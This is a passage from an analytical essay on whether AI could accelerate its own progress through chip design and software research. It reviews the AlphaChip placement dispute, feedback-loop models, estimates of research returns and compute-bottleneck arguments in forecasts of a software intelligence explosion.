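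The factory prints each layer of the chip with light and a patterned plate called a mask. The light often has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, several times the width of the features it prints, so the image blurs. A mask with the intended shapes would print rounded corners and lines of the wrong width. Software simulates the blurring and works backward to find distorted mask shapes that will print the intended ones.

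In a chip factory, software schedules wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, through hundreds of steps. It also adjusts the machines after each measurement and searches images for defects. If better control raised the share of working chips on a wafer from 60% to 66%, each working chip would cost about 9% less without any change to its design.

### AlphaChip

The best-documented AI contribution to chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which arranges a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. It places the blocks one at a time on an empty grid and, after the last one, gets a score based on wire length and crowding. AlphaChip learns by trial and error, and its developers train it on blocks from earlier chips before using it on a new one.

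Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip produces a layout in hours, while people take weeks or months. According to Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the v5e version of its TPU AI chip, which it taped out in August 2020. It used 15 in the v5p a year later and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. Google also adopted seven for Axion, a general-purpose processor. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip reduced wire length by 3.2% in the v5e and 6.2% in Trillium compared with human experts. Shorter wires usually save power and time, but a 6.2% reduction in wire length doesn't make a chip 6.2% faster.

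Other researchers have disputed that AlphaChip is better than existing methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human designers, a commercial program from Cadence and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is an old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps.

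Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, replied that the critics had weakened it in their original experiments by skipping the training on earlier blocks, using 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and stopping some runs too soon. The critics had also tested it on older manufacturing technologies. When laying out one processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without the earlier training to approach the result it could reach in six hours with it. In a blind study inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, but the programs' licenses prohibit publishing the full comparison.

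Cheng and colleagues have since revised their paper to answer these objections. They used the trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, ten times as many collecting processes, longer runs and some 7-nanometer designs. These are their results for the largest of the 7-nanometer designs, with one GPU counted as ten ordinary processors:

| Method | Wire length (meters) | Power (milliwatts) | Processor-hours |
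|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained by Google | 27.2 | 1,402 | about 37,900 |
| Simulated annealing | 26.9 | 1,402 | about 815 |
| Cadence's program | 23.3 | 1,343 | about 9 |
| Human expert | 24.6 | 1,354 | not applicable |

Cadence's program produced the shortest wiring in eight of nine combinations of design and technology. Simulated annealing scored better than AlphaChip in six of the nine, though AlphaChip's layouts had better timing than annealing's in six. The score poorly predicted the finished chip's power and timing. Among 30 good layouts of one processor, its rank correlation was 0.32 with power and below 0.1 with each of the two timing measures. Goldie and colleagues had contested an earlier version of that analysis.

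Both sides had a stake in the result. Google's researchers were defending their own invention, and Kahng was the senior author of an earlier placement method that they claimed AlphaChip had beaten. Igor Markov, another prominent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* investigated the complaints and upheld the original paper.

The public tests are good evidence that AlphaChip isn't generally better than the tools chip designers already had. They can't show whether it helped Google, because TPU designs are secret and AlphaChip may work best on chips like the 20 TPU blocks Google used to train the released version. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points to one likely weakness: a simple score leaves out power delivery, electrical behavior and other factors that good placement depends on.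 It suggests learning the score from expert layouts.

Who is right about AlphaChip may not matter much for hardware progress. In Cheng and colleagues' nine comparisons, layouts from Cadence's program used between 2% more and 8% less power than AlphaChip's. Even the largest difference is small compared with the recent 49% annual increase in computation per dollar.

### What AI had designed by late 2026

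Newer systems work on much more of the design. The most important example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that OpenAI developed with Broadcom, because it is close to production. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI designed it with AI assistance in half the usual development time. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) puts the time to tape-out at about nine months, compared with a usual design cycle of 18 to 24 months. It isn't clear how much of the time saved was due to AI, since Broadcom has designed many chips and a chip for a narrow purpose can be simpler than a general one.

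Other projects give AI a larger role but are further from production. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) describes an AI accelerator from the startup Architect Labs. An AI system wrote the accelerator's circuit description, tests, drivers and other software in under two weeks. The accelerator runs a transformer, but only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. Using an FPGA avoids manufacturing a new chip, but the same circuits would normally be faster and use less power on a chip made for them.

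*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, a processor design with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor core. The ratio was 3.83 on the 15 programs that AI hadn't tuned for it. These figures come from tests before manufacture, and a simple core is easier to beat than the best available chip.

AlphaChip's layouts therefore remain the strongest evidence of AI-designed parts in chips now in use. A shortage of training data is one obstacle to faster progress. Huxiu notes that most real designs stay inside chip companies, and Forethought adds that much of the field's expertise passes from master to apprentice. An AI company, by contrast, can collect data on AI research from its own staff.

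### How long each round takes

Designing a chip usually takes 18 to 24 months. The factory then makes masks and produces the first wafers, engineers test the chips, and buyers install them. Forethought expects that introducing new technology into existing factories will take months, and that producing a large stock of new chips will take many months more.

Google's record suggests a similar delay. Its tape-outs with AlphaChip were about 13 months apart, but Trillium, taped out in October 2022, was still the newest publicly available TPU in November 2024. A better placement program in 2022 could therefore still be affecting AI research two years later, by which time AI systems would have changed considerably.

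Faster design shortens only part of this delay. Suppose design takes 21 months, and production, testing and installation take another 12 months regardless of how fast the design is finished. Cutting design to nine months, as OpenAI reportedly did, would reduce design time by 57% but the total by only 36%, from 33 months to 21.

AI could shorten the remaining steps by improving factory control or finding errors before manufacture. But Forethought expects chip research to be harder to automate than software research, partly because many chip experiments have to be done physically. A new training method can be in use within weeks, so software could go through several rounds of improvement before one new chip arrives.

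### Revenue from software buys more chips

Better software can give an AI company more compute without improving chips. It makes the company's model more useful, so customers pay more for it, and the company spends some of the money on more chips. It then uses those chips to run more experiments and train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within AI companies.

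In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the combined strength of the feedback loops exceeds one. A loop's strength is roughly the product of its *elasticities*, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. As an invented example, if 1% more capability raises revenue by 1%, compute grows in proportion to revenue, and 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.3%, this loop contributes 0.3 and the others must contribute more than 0.7. If the company's stock of chips were fixed, this loop would contribute nothing, and the others would have to contribute more than one.

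This works best for a single company, which can buy more chips without raising their price much. If every AI company buys more, they compete for the output of the same factories, and some of the extra revenue only raises chip prices. Making many more chips requires new factories, so this loop can also take years. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calculation, partly because they expect it to be slow.

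The loop mostly produces growth in compute, not hardware progress, although chipmakers can spend part of their higher revenue on research. It is probably stronger now than the loop through chip design, because larger budgets have contributed more than better chips to recent growth in training compute. However, AI companies also spend investors' money, so their chip purchases can far exceed what their software has earned.

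### Two weak loops can sustain each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study what happens when progress in one field helps research in others. They put the elasticities in a matrix with a row and a column for each field. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds one.

The simplest case has two fields, software efficiency A and computation per dollar H. With made-up elasticities, their yearly gains might be:

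gain in A = constant × A^0.6 × H^0.5

gain in H = constant × A^0.5 × H^0.6

The exponent 0.6 measures each field's effect on its own progress, and 0.5 measures its effect on the other's. If chips stop improving and software efficiency (A) doubles, the next year's gain in A is 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as large as before. But A is now twice as large, so its percentage growth rate has fallen by 24%, and each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. Hardware progress would slow in the same way if software stopped improving.

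Now suppose A and H both double. Each yearly gain is 2^(0.6 + 0.5), or about 2.14, times as large, so both growth rates rise by 7%. Each later doubling takes less time than the one before. The dominant eigenvalue here is 1.1, the sum of the exponents, because the matrix of exponents multiplies equal changes in A and H by 1.1.

The acceleration is gradual at first. If the first doubling takes a year, the doubling time falls to six months only after ten doublings, which take about seven and a half years. Manufacturing delays, which this calculation ignores, would lengthen that time.

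The effect has to be strong enough in both directions. In this example, acceleration requires the product of the two cross effects to be greater than 0.4 × 0.4, because each field's own effect is 0.4 short of one. If hardware's effect on software stays at 0.5, the result depends on software's effect on hardware:

| Effect of software on hardware | Dominant eigenvalue | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
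| 0.5 | 1.10 | rises |
| 0.32 | 1.00 | stays constant |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | falls |
| 0 | 0.60 | falls |

However much better chips help software, then, the two can't sustain each other unless software also helps chips.

Davidson and colleagues' own simulation, calibrated to trends in AI, is much more dramatic. In it, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and just 5% of the work in other fields. The simulation also includes the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

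Infinite growth is physically impossible, so this can only mean that the model predicts extremely fast growth until something outside the model slows it. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current technology and about a millionfold before reaching a limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated.

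Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance that software alone could sustain acceleration once AI does all the research, and about a 75% chance that software and chip technology together could. The higher figure relies on chip research having been very productive in the past, when each doubling of all its inputs went with about five doublings of computation per dollar. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so doubling the thinking alone would achieve less.

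### Was Hanson right to dismiss algorithms?

Better design programs seem to have added little to chips directly, at least in placement, the one step with good public measurements. Cheng and colleagues laid out the same small processor with three successive versions of Cadence's program, 19.1 to 21.1. The newest version needed 4% less wire than the oldest, and all three layouts used the same power. This suggests that better placement has not been a main driver of hardware progress.

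But this test replaced one program and left the rest of the design process unchanged. Engineers limited to the tools of twenty years ago might be unable to finish a modern chip at all, and by that comparison the whole chip would count as a gain from better software.

Algorithms also influence which chips are worth making. Chipmakers added circuits for matrix multiplication and four-bit numbers to suit neural networks. Some hardware progress in AI therefore comes from knowing which calculations the software needs. Software can also improve a chip's design directly, as when Google's AlphaEvolve found a way to simplify a circuit in a future TPU.

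Hanson was probably right that algorithms didn't set the pace of hardware progress in the decades he considered. Each generation of chips needed new software, but it also needed new printing machines, materials and factories. There is little evidence that chipmakers usually had these ready and were waiting for an algorithm. That could change if AI does the work of chip engineers as well as improving their tools. Huxiu puts the yearly labor cost of chip design at more than $80 billion, and automating much of that work would matter far more than reducing a chip's wiring by a few percent.

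The other explanation he set aside, that better programming tools speed up both fields, now looks more plausible than it did in 2013. Language models that write code for AI research can also write circuit descriptions and tests, and AI companies are connecting their coding agents to chip-design software. This can't explain why algorithms and hardware improved at similar rates before such models existed. But from now on, algorithms and hardware could speed up together because the same AI systems work on both, even if progress in one does little to help the other.

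## What limits a takeoff driven by software alone

New chips arrive slowly, so the first stage of any acceleration driven by AI researchers would run mostly on chips that already existed. How far it could go depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how much of the work needs computing power, which extra researchers can't supply.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

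Forethought uses a toy example to show what happens when ideas get harder to find. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

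Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. Infinitely many of them would take eight months in total. In reality, progress would hit a physical limit first.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows if it takes more. The *returns to research*, r, measure this as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The value of r is about 0.6 in the slowing example and about 1.7 in the accelerating one.

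Progress can stay fast for a while even as it slows. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings would improve software about 30-fold in under a year, before the slowdown became severe.

### One growth law, three conditions

Most of the literature uses some version of this growth law:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × F(L, E)^λ

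A is software efficiency, L is research labor and E is experiment compute. The function F combines L and E into research effort. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much researchers get in one another's way; if λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

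growth rate of A = A^(−β) × F(L, E)^λ

Progress accelerates if the right-hand side rises as A rises. In a software-only takeoff, E stays fixed, while L grows in proportion to A because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress accelerates then depends on F.

**If only labor matters**, F is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

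**If experiments matter too**, the usual choice for F is a *Cobb-Douglas* function, E^ε × L^(1 − ε). The exponent ε is the compute share, which means that 1% more experiment compute raises research effort by ε percent. If E is fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^((1 − ε)λ − β), so growth accelerates only if (1 − ε)r is above 1. For example, if ε is two thirds, r has to be above 3.

If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips whenever A doubles. The useful quantity of experiments is then A × E instead of E. Both inputs grow in proportion to A, so F does too, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

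With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. If only labor matters, each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 15%. If compute has a share of two thirds and experiments still need as much compute as before, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%.

All three conditions assume that AI can do every part of the research. In GovAI's model, people still do a shrinking share of the tasks, and the slower of two processes determines the condition: the growth in effective compute as software improves, or the automation of the remaining tasks.

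### Putting numbers on r

When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas exactly offsets the growth in research effort. r then equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025 give a rough estimate. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 1.3 and 0.85, and threefold yearly software progress is 1.1. Compute's share can be estimated from budgets, because a company that spends its money well will divide it according to what each input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues use the same reasoning and cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' pay, which leaves about 0.67 for compute.

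growth rate of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.95

(1 − ε)r = 0.33 × 0.95 = 0.3

By this calculation, r is just below the threshold if only labor matters and far below it after accounting for fixed experiment compute. But the result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The next table covers the range of rates Ho considers likely, including his best guess of tenfold a year.

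| Software gain per year | r | (1 − ε)r |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

If software improves tenfold a year, r is well above 1, but the figure corrected for compute is still below 1. Software would have to improve about 33-fold a year for the corrected figure to reach 1.

Even if better software lets researchers run experiments with less compute, the middle column is not the right one to use. Better software must have had the same effect in the past, so past research effort grew faster than the calculation assumes. Including this effect adds 0.67 × 1.1 to the growth of effort, which becomes 1.89, and r falls to about 0.6. With tenfold progress a year, r is about 0.85. As long as F is Cobb-Douglas, r reaches 1 at 33-fold progress a year whether or not the compute savings are included.

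These figures may be too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Counting those researchers would lower the growth of effort and raise r.

Other estimates compare software progress with the number of researchers in a field. Forethought reports values of 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for a type of trial-and-error learning, 3.5 for SAT solvers, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for chess. The image recognition estimate rests on the best data, yet it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Computing power also grew in all these fields over the same period and contributed to the progress, so the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution.

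In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it step by step for a takeoff with fixed hardware.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable AI, not just cheaper AI | 2.8 |
| Add gains from post-training | 4 |
| Remove growth in experiment compute | 3 |
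| Remove access to ever larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy discoveries running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Their 1.2 already corrects for fixed compute, so it is comparable to the last column of the previous table. It is four times the figure there for threefold progress. Much of the difference comes from their first adjustment. Doubling training efficiency can produce a smarter model instead of the same model at half the cost, and they judged the smarter model to be worth about as much as two doublings in the number of AI researchers. They based this estimate on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. When they counted only gains that make AI cheaper to run, they got an r of about 1 to 2 before any deduction for fixed hardware.

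The two deductions for hardware cut r by more than half. The larger one is for inventions that researchers could find only because nobody had yet worked at the latest scale of hardware. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden compared two measurements of progress in image recognition, a doubling every nine months over all levels of performance and a doubling every 16 months for models that match AlexNet, and multiplied r by the ratio, 9/16. However, some of the gap may be unrelated to hardware, because matching AlexNet had become an easy target.

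Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, with today's partly automated research, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. They assumed that r is 1 and used the index to measure how much better software improves models. They roughly estimate that each point gained since early 2025 has made research 9% more productive, even accepting Anthropic engineers' high estimates of how much AI helps them. They expect this percentage to rise, because recent improvements in AI have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

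### A ceiling on speed

The Cobb-Douglas function is generous to a takeoff in one respect. It assumes that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, so research effort can grow forever on fixed chips. A more general function, with *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), drops that assumption:

F = (α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is a weight between the two inputs, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input can limit F. Suppose E and L both start at 1, and L grows without limit while E stays fixed. L^ρ then shrinks toward zero, so F cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). If α is 0.5, the ceiling is 32 for ρ = −0.2 and about 5.7 for ρ = −0.4.

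Davidson works through this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where F is the speed of software progress relative to today's. The table shows the formula's results when research labor increases but compute doesn't.

| Research labor | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
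| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of ρ makes little difference if labor grows tenfold, but it changes the answer by a factor of almost 200 if labor grows a millionfold.

The value of −0.4 comes from economists' measurements of how readily American factories replace machines with workers. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to show that a software-only takeoff might stop before efficiency had risen tenfold. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

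Once research effort reaches this ceiling, the growth rate of A depends only on A^(−β), which falls as ideas get harder to find. If ρ is negative and the quantity of experiments is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, points out that in that case a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

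Reducing the compute each experiment needs makes much more difference here than in the Cobb-Douglas case. If every doubling of A allows twice as many useful experiments, labor and experiments both double. Research effort then doubles too, whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling disappears. The ceiling therefore depends largely on whether researchers can use more efficient software to run more of the experiments they need.

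### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of either input puts a ceiling on progress. Labor can replace compute well enough to avoid that ceiling if σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from changes in prices. Computation has become much cheaper compared with researchers' wages, so companies have had a reason to use more compute per employee, and σ measures how strongly they respond. They put σ at 2.58, based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 28% more compute per employee. By this estimate, compute and labor substitute for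 each other easily.

Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which get bigger every year. Another version of the analysis accounts for this by using research compute divided by the compute used for training as the input, which lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

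The estimates differ because a FLOP became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Throughout, companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. If the price of what they were buying was falling, the growing share suggests that they were replacing labor with compute. If the price was rising faster than wages, they presumably couldn't do without compute.

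Whitfill and Wu give one argument for the second version. If the first were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second version has a serious data problem, though. Nobody had yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, where it cancels out. The equation then estimates only how staff numbers moved with prices, which is weak evidence about experiments.

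*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. It concludes that a software-driven explosion doesn't look possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they must. Better records of what companies spend on research might settle that question.

### Davidson's replies, and what can be said against them

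Davidson accepts that a ceiling is possible but thinks it is much higher than the figures from manufacturing suggest. Those figures usually measure the effects, within a year or so, of changing the ratio of workers to machines by about a factor of two. An AI takeoff would change the ratio by a factor of thousands or millions, and CES functions have never been tested over such a range. Longer studies also find values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that people gradually invent new ways of working that suit whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might do this in days.

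The first of these points doesn't favor either side, since the true limit could just as easily be harsher than the formula implies as milder. The evidence from longer periods is also less helpful than it looks, because economies were building more machines during the decades in which they adapted to having more workers. That evidence doesn't show how far people can reorganize their work when the stock of machines never grows.

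Another reply is that AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, whereas factory data cover only changes in number. A survey asked eight people who work in AI research how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best, and their median answer was six times. Yet in a CES function, better researchers are just a larger L and meet the same ceiling. They could raise it only by getting more out of each experiment. This is quite plausible, since good researchers choose tests that answer important questions and stop hopeless ones early, but an opinion survey can't measure how large these savings would be.

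Davidson puts more weight on the argument that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. One objection is that the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest models, and better software doesn't increase their number because companies use the same software gains to improve the largest models. He answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were a tight bottleneck, software progress should have slowed down, but it didn't.

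That history is less decisive than it seems. A company may have kept its number of near-frontier experiments steady by spending more on compute every year, in which case its record doesn't show how well it could do with fewer. But a steady number would strengthen the case for a takeoff, because the number would also stay steady with a fixed stock of chips. If OpenAI's software improved at a rate of 1.1 while its staff grew at 0.85 and its near-frontier experiments didn't increase, the returns to labor alone were about 1.3, which is above the threshold in a Cobb-Douglas model. However, much of the improvement may have come from larger training runs rather than larger staffs.

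A company could also reduce the compute that near-frontier experiments need by no longer trying to improve its best model. It would use each software gain to train an equally good model with less compute, so its experiments would shrink too. The takeoff would then produce more copies of the same AI instead of smarter AI, at least for a time.

Davidson also doubts that the ceilings are so low. A ceiling of 5.7 means that trillions of perfect researchers could speed up today's software progress less than sixfold. He considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and any below 30 doubtful, because unlimited talent could do so much, such as removing bugs before a run starts, tuning every part of the software, designing better tests and learning more from small ones. It's also hard to see why the current workforce should be so close to the limit. If OpenAI's researchers thought ten times more slowly,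 its progress would presumably suffer a lot, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster thinking ran out at exactly the human level.

Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic can accept a low ceiling. It may not be a coincidence that companies are near it, since they choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy. A company whose researchers were much slower would buy fewer chips, and one with far more chips than its staff could use would hire until both inputs were scarce.

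Davidson and Houlden estimate how much software progress would initially speed up if AI replaced each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labor would increase 900-fold, but their median estimate is that progress would be only 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. Five researchers who were asked about this scenario gave answers that imply a speedup of 10 to 28 times, depending on how the question was put, and a Cobb-Douglas calculation with a compute share of one half gives about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

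Finally, Davidson argues that a compute bottleneck would have to block every way of improving AI to stop progress. Researchers might still rely on small experiments, collect better data, or write programs that help a finished model plan and use tools. But a method that needs little compute may soon stop yielding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of computation, while spending on human researchers kept yielding improvements for longer.

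Overall, Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, he says, compute would make little difference early in a takeoff and a large difference later. But the early period may be short, since with 1,000 times as much labor, progress at ρ = −0.2 is already only a third as fast as at ρ = 0.

### A separate limit on training compute

Even if AI researchers could identify the best algorithm without running any tests, they would still have to train a model with it on the chips available. Those chips would limit the algorithm's benefit if its full advantage appeared only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

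Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model. Forecasters usually assume that capability, C, depends on software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so C = A × T. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better software now helps only as long as there is enough training compute to take advantage of it. The units in this example are arbitrary:

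| Software efficiency (A) | Training compute (T) | C in the usual model | C in the extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two models agree until A reaches 100. After that, another tenfold improvement in algorithms achieves nothing until the company has more compute for training, and then capability jumps 100-fold. With T fixed, capability cannexceed T². Someone who watched A and T rise together would see no difference between the two models until compute stopped growing.

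Real algorithms don't behave so abruptly, and nobody knows whether today's software is near such a limit. But a milder version of the same effect also changes the estimates of r. Ho points out in his essay that existing models of a takeoff attribute all software progress to research effort, or to research effort and experiments. If part of the measured progress came from using older inventions in ever larger training runs, researchers' work accounts for less of it. If it accounts for half, on a logarithmic scale, the estimates for OpenAI fall from 0.95 to about 0.5 with threefold yearly progress, and from 2 to 1 with tenfold progress, even before any correction for experiment compute.

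The best reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because their employers kept increasing the size of those runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company with growing budgets has little reason to look for a method that works well only on small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would look for algorithms that make better use of their existing compute, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this *directed technical change*. Rapid progress might then continue, although most of the measured gains so far came from algorithms suited to large training runs.

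It is uncertain how well this would work. Academics have had good reason to look for small-scale improvements for years, and the small-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues could identify came to only about 20-fold in a decade. Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found them already. But academics have had a tiny fraction of the talent that a takeoff would supply. A leading company's fixed compute would also be enormous by academic standards, and few people have tried to get the most out of training runs of that size without planning a larger one.

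Better data might avoid the problem altogether. Ho suggests that AI systems could perhaps sustain an explosion just by building better practice environments for other AI systems, though he adds that data improvements could also depend on scale. The limit on training compute matters less for methods that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. Those methods would let a company run more AI researchers even if it couldn't train a smarter model.

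### The time it takes to retrain

Every new generation of AI also has to be trained, which currently takes months. If each generation improved only a little on the last, the loop would advance slowly no matter how quickly the researchers worked.

A company could use some of its software gains to shorten its training runs. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold improvement in efficiency, which would let the company finish its next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If each run is somewhat shorter than the one before, training delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it.

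Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation by requiring the length of a training run to halve each time the pace of software progress doubled. In a typical accelerating case, the requirement raised the number of software doublings needed to double the pace from about five to about six. The chance of a very fast takeoff hardly changed.

That result assumes that gains in efficiency can make up for lost training compute. A run a third as long on the same chips uses a third of the FLOP. In the extreme model above, where capability can't exceed T², this would reduce the maximum capability to a ninth of what it was. Retraining would then be a much more serious obstacle, and companies would have to choose between training new generations faster and making them more capable.

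### What forecasters expect

Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) in less than a year without more hardware.

Ho gave about a 15% chance to nearly the same event, five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. He estimated that software had recently been improving tenfold a year, and at that rate the same progress would take five years. At threefold a year, it would take more than ten.

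Davidson and Houlden gave much higher odds, but for different events. They put the chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. They count a tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of progress from compute and software combined, so these events are gains of at least three and ten orders of magnitude, compared with five in the other two forecasts. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities assume that a company has already automated all its AI research and doesn't stop to check that the results are safe. Because their model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, nothing in it limits the speed of progress except a distant cap on how efficient software can become.

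The event they consider 60% likely could happen without progress continuing to accelerate. If automation made software progress eight times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a year would bring eight years of software gains, which they would count as four years of overall progress. The explosions in 49% of GovAI's simulations do require the growth rate to keep rising as software improves, but not to reach any particular speed within a year.

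## Tests of whether software progress needs hardware growth

Forecasts of a software-only takeoff differ so much partly because nobody has seen a leading AI company keep doing research with a fixed stock of chips. The closest evidence comes from contests on fixed hardware, developers who have trouble getting chips, and companies where AI has suddenly added a lot of research labor.

### Why past trends fit opposite theories

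Cunningham and colleagues assume, based on several published estimates, that research staff, compute and software efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. If the growth rate of software efficiency is a weighted average of the growth rates of research staff and compute, then any set of weights predicts that software efficiency also roughly tripled every year.

The weights matter once one input stops growing. If compute stayed fixed while labor kept tripling each year, software would still improve threefold a year if only labor mattered, about 1.7-fold if both inputs mattered equally, and eventually not at all if only compute mattered. We can't use data from years when both inputs tripled to determine which case is right.

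The inputs grow together because the same investors and customers pay for both. This makes it hard to rule out the rival explanation, suggested by one of Hanson's readers, that a growing workforce drives software progress.

Sudden changes don't help much either, because several things tend to change at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress from around the time reasoning models arrived. In the same few months, companies let models use more compute on each answer and trained them more by trial and error. One of the paper's four measures, based on a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training hadn't focused on those conditions.

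### A contest on eight chips

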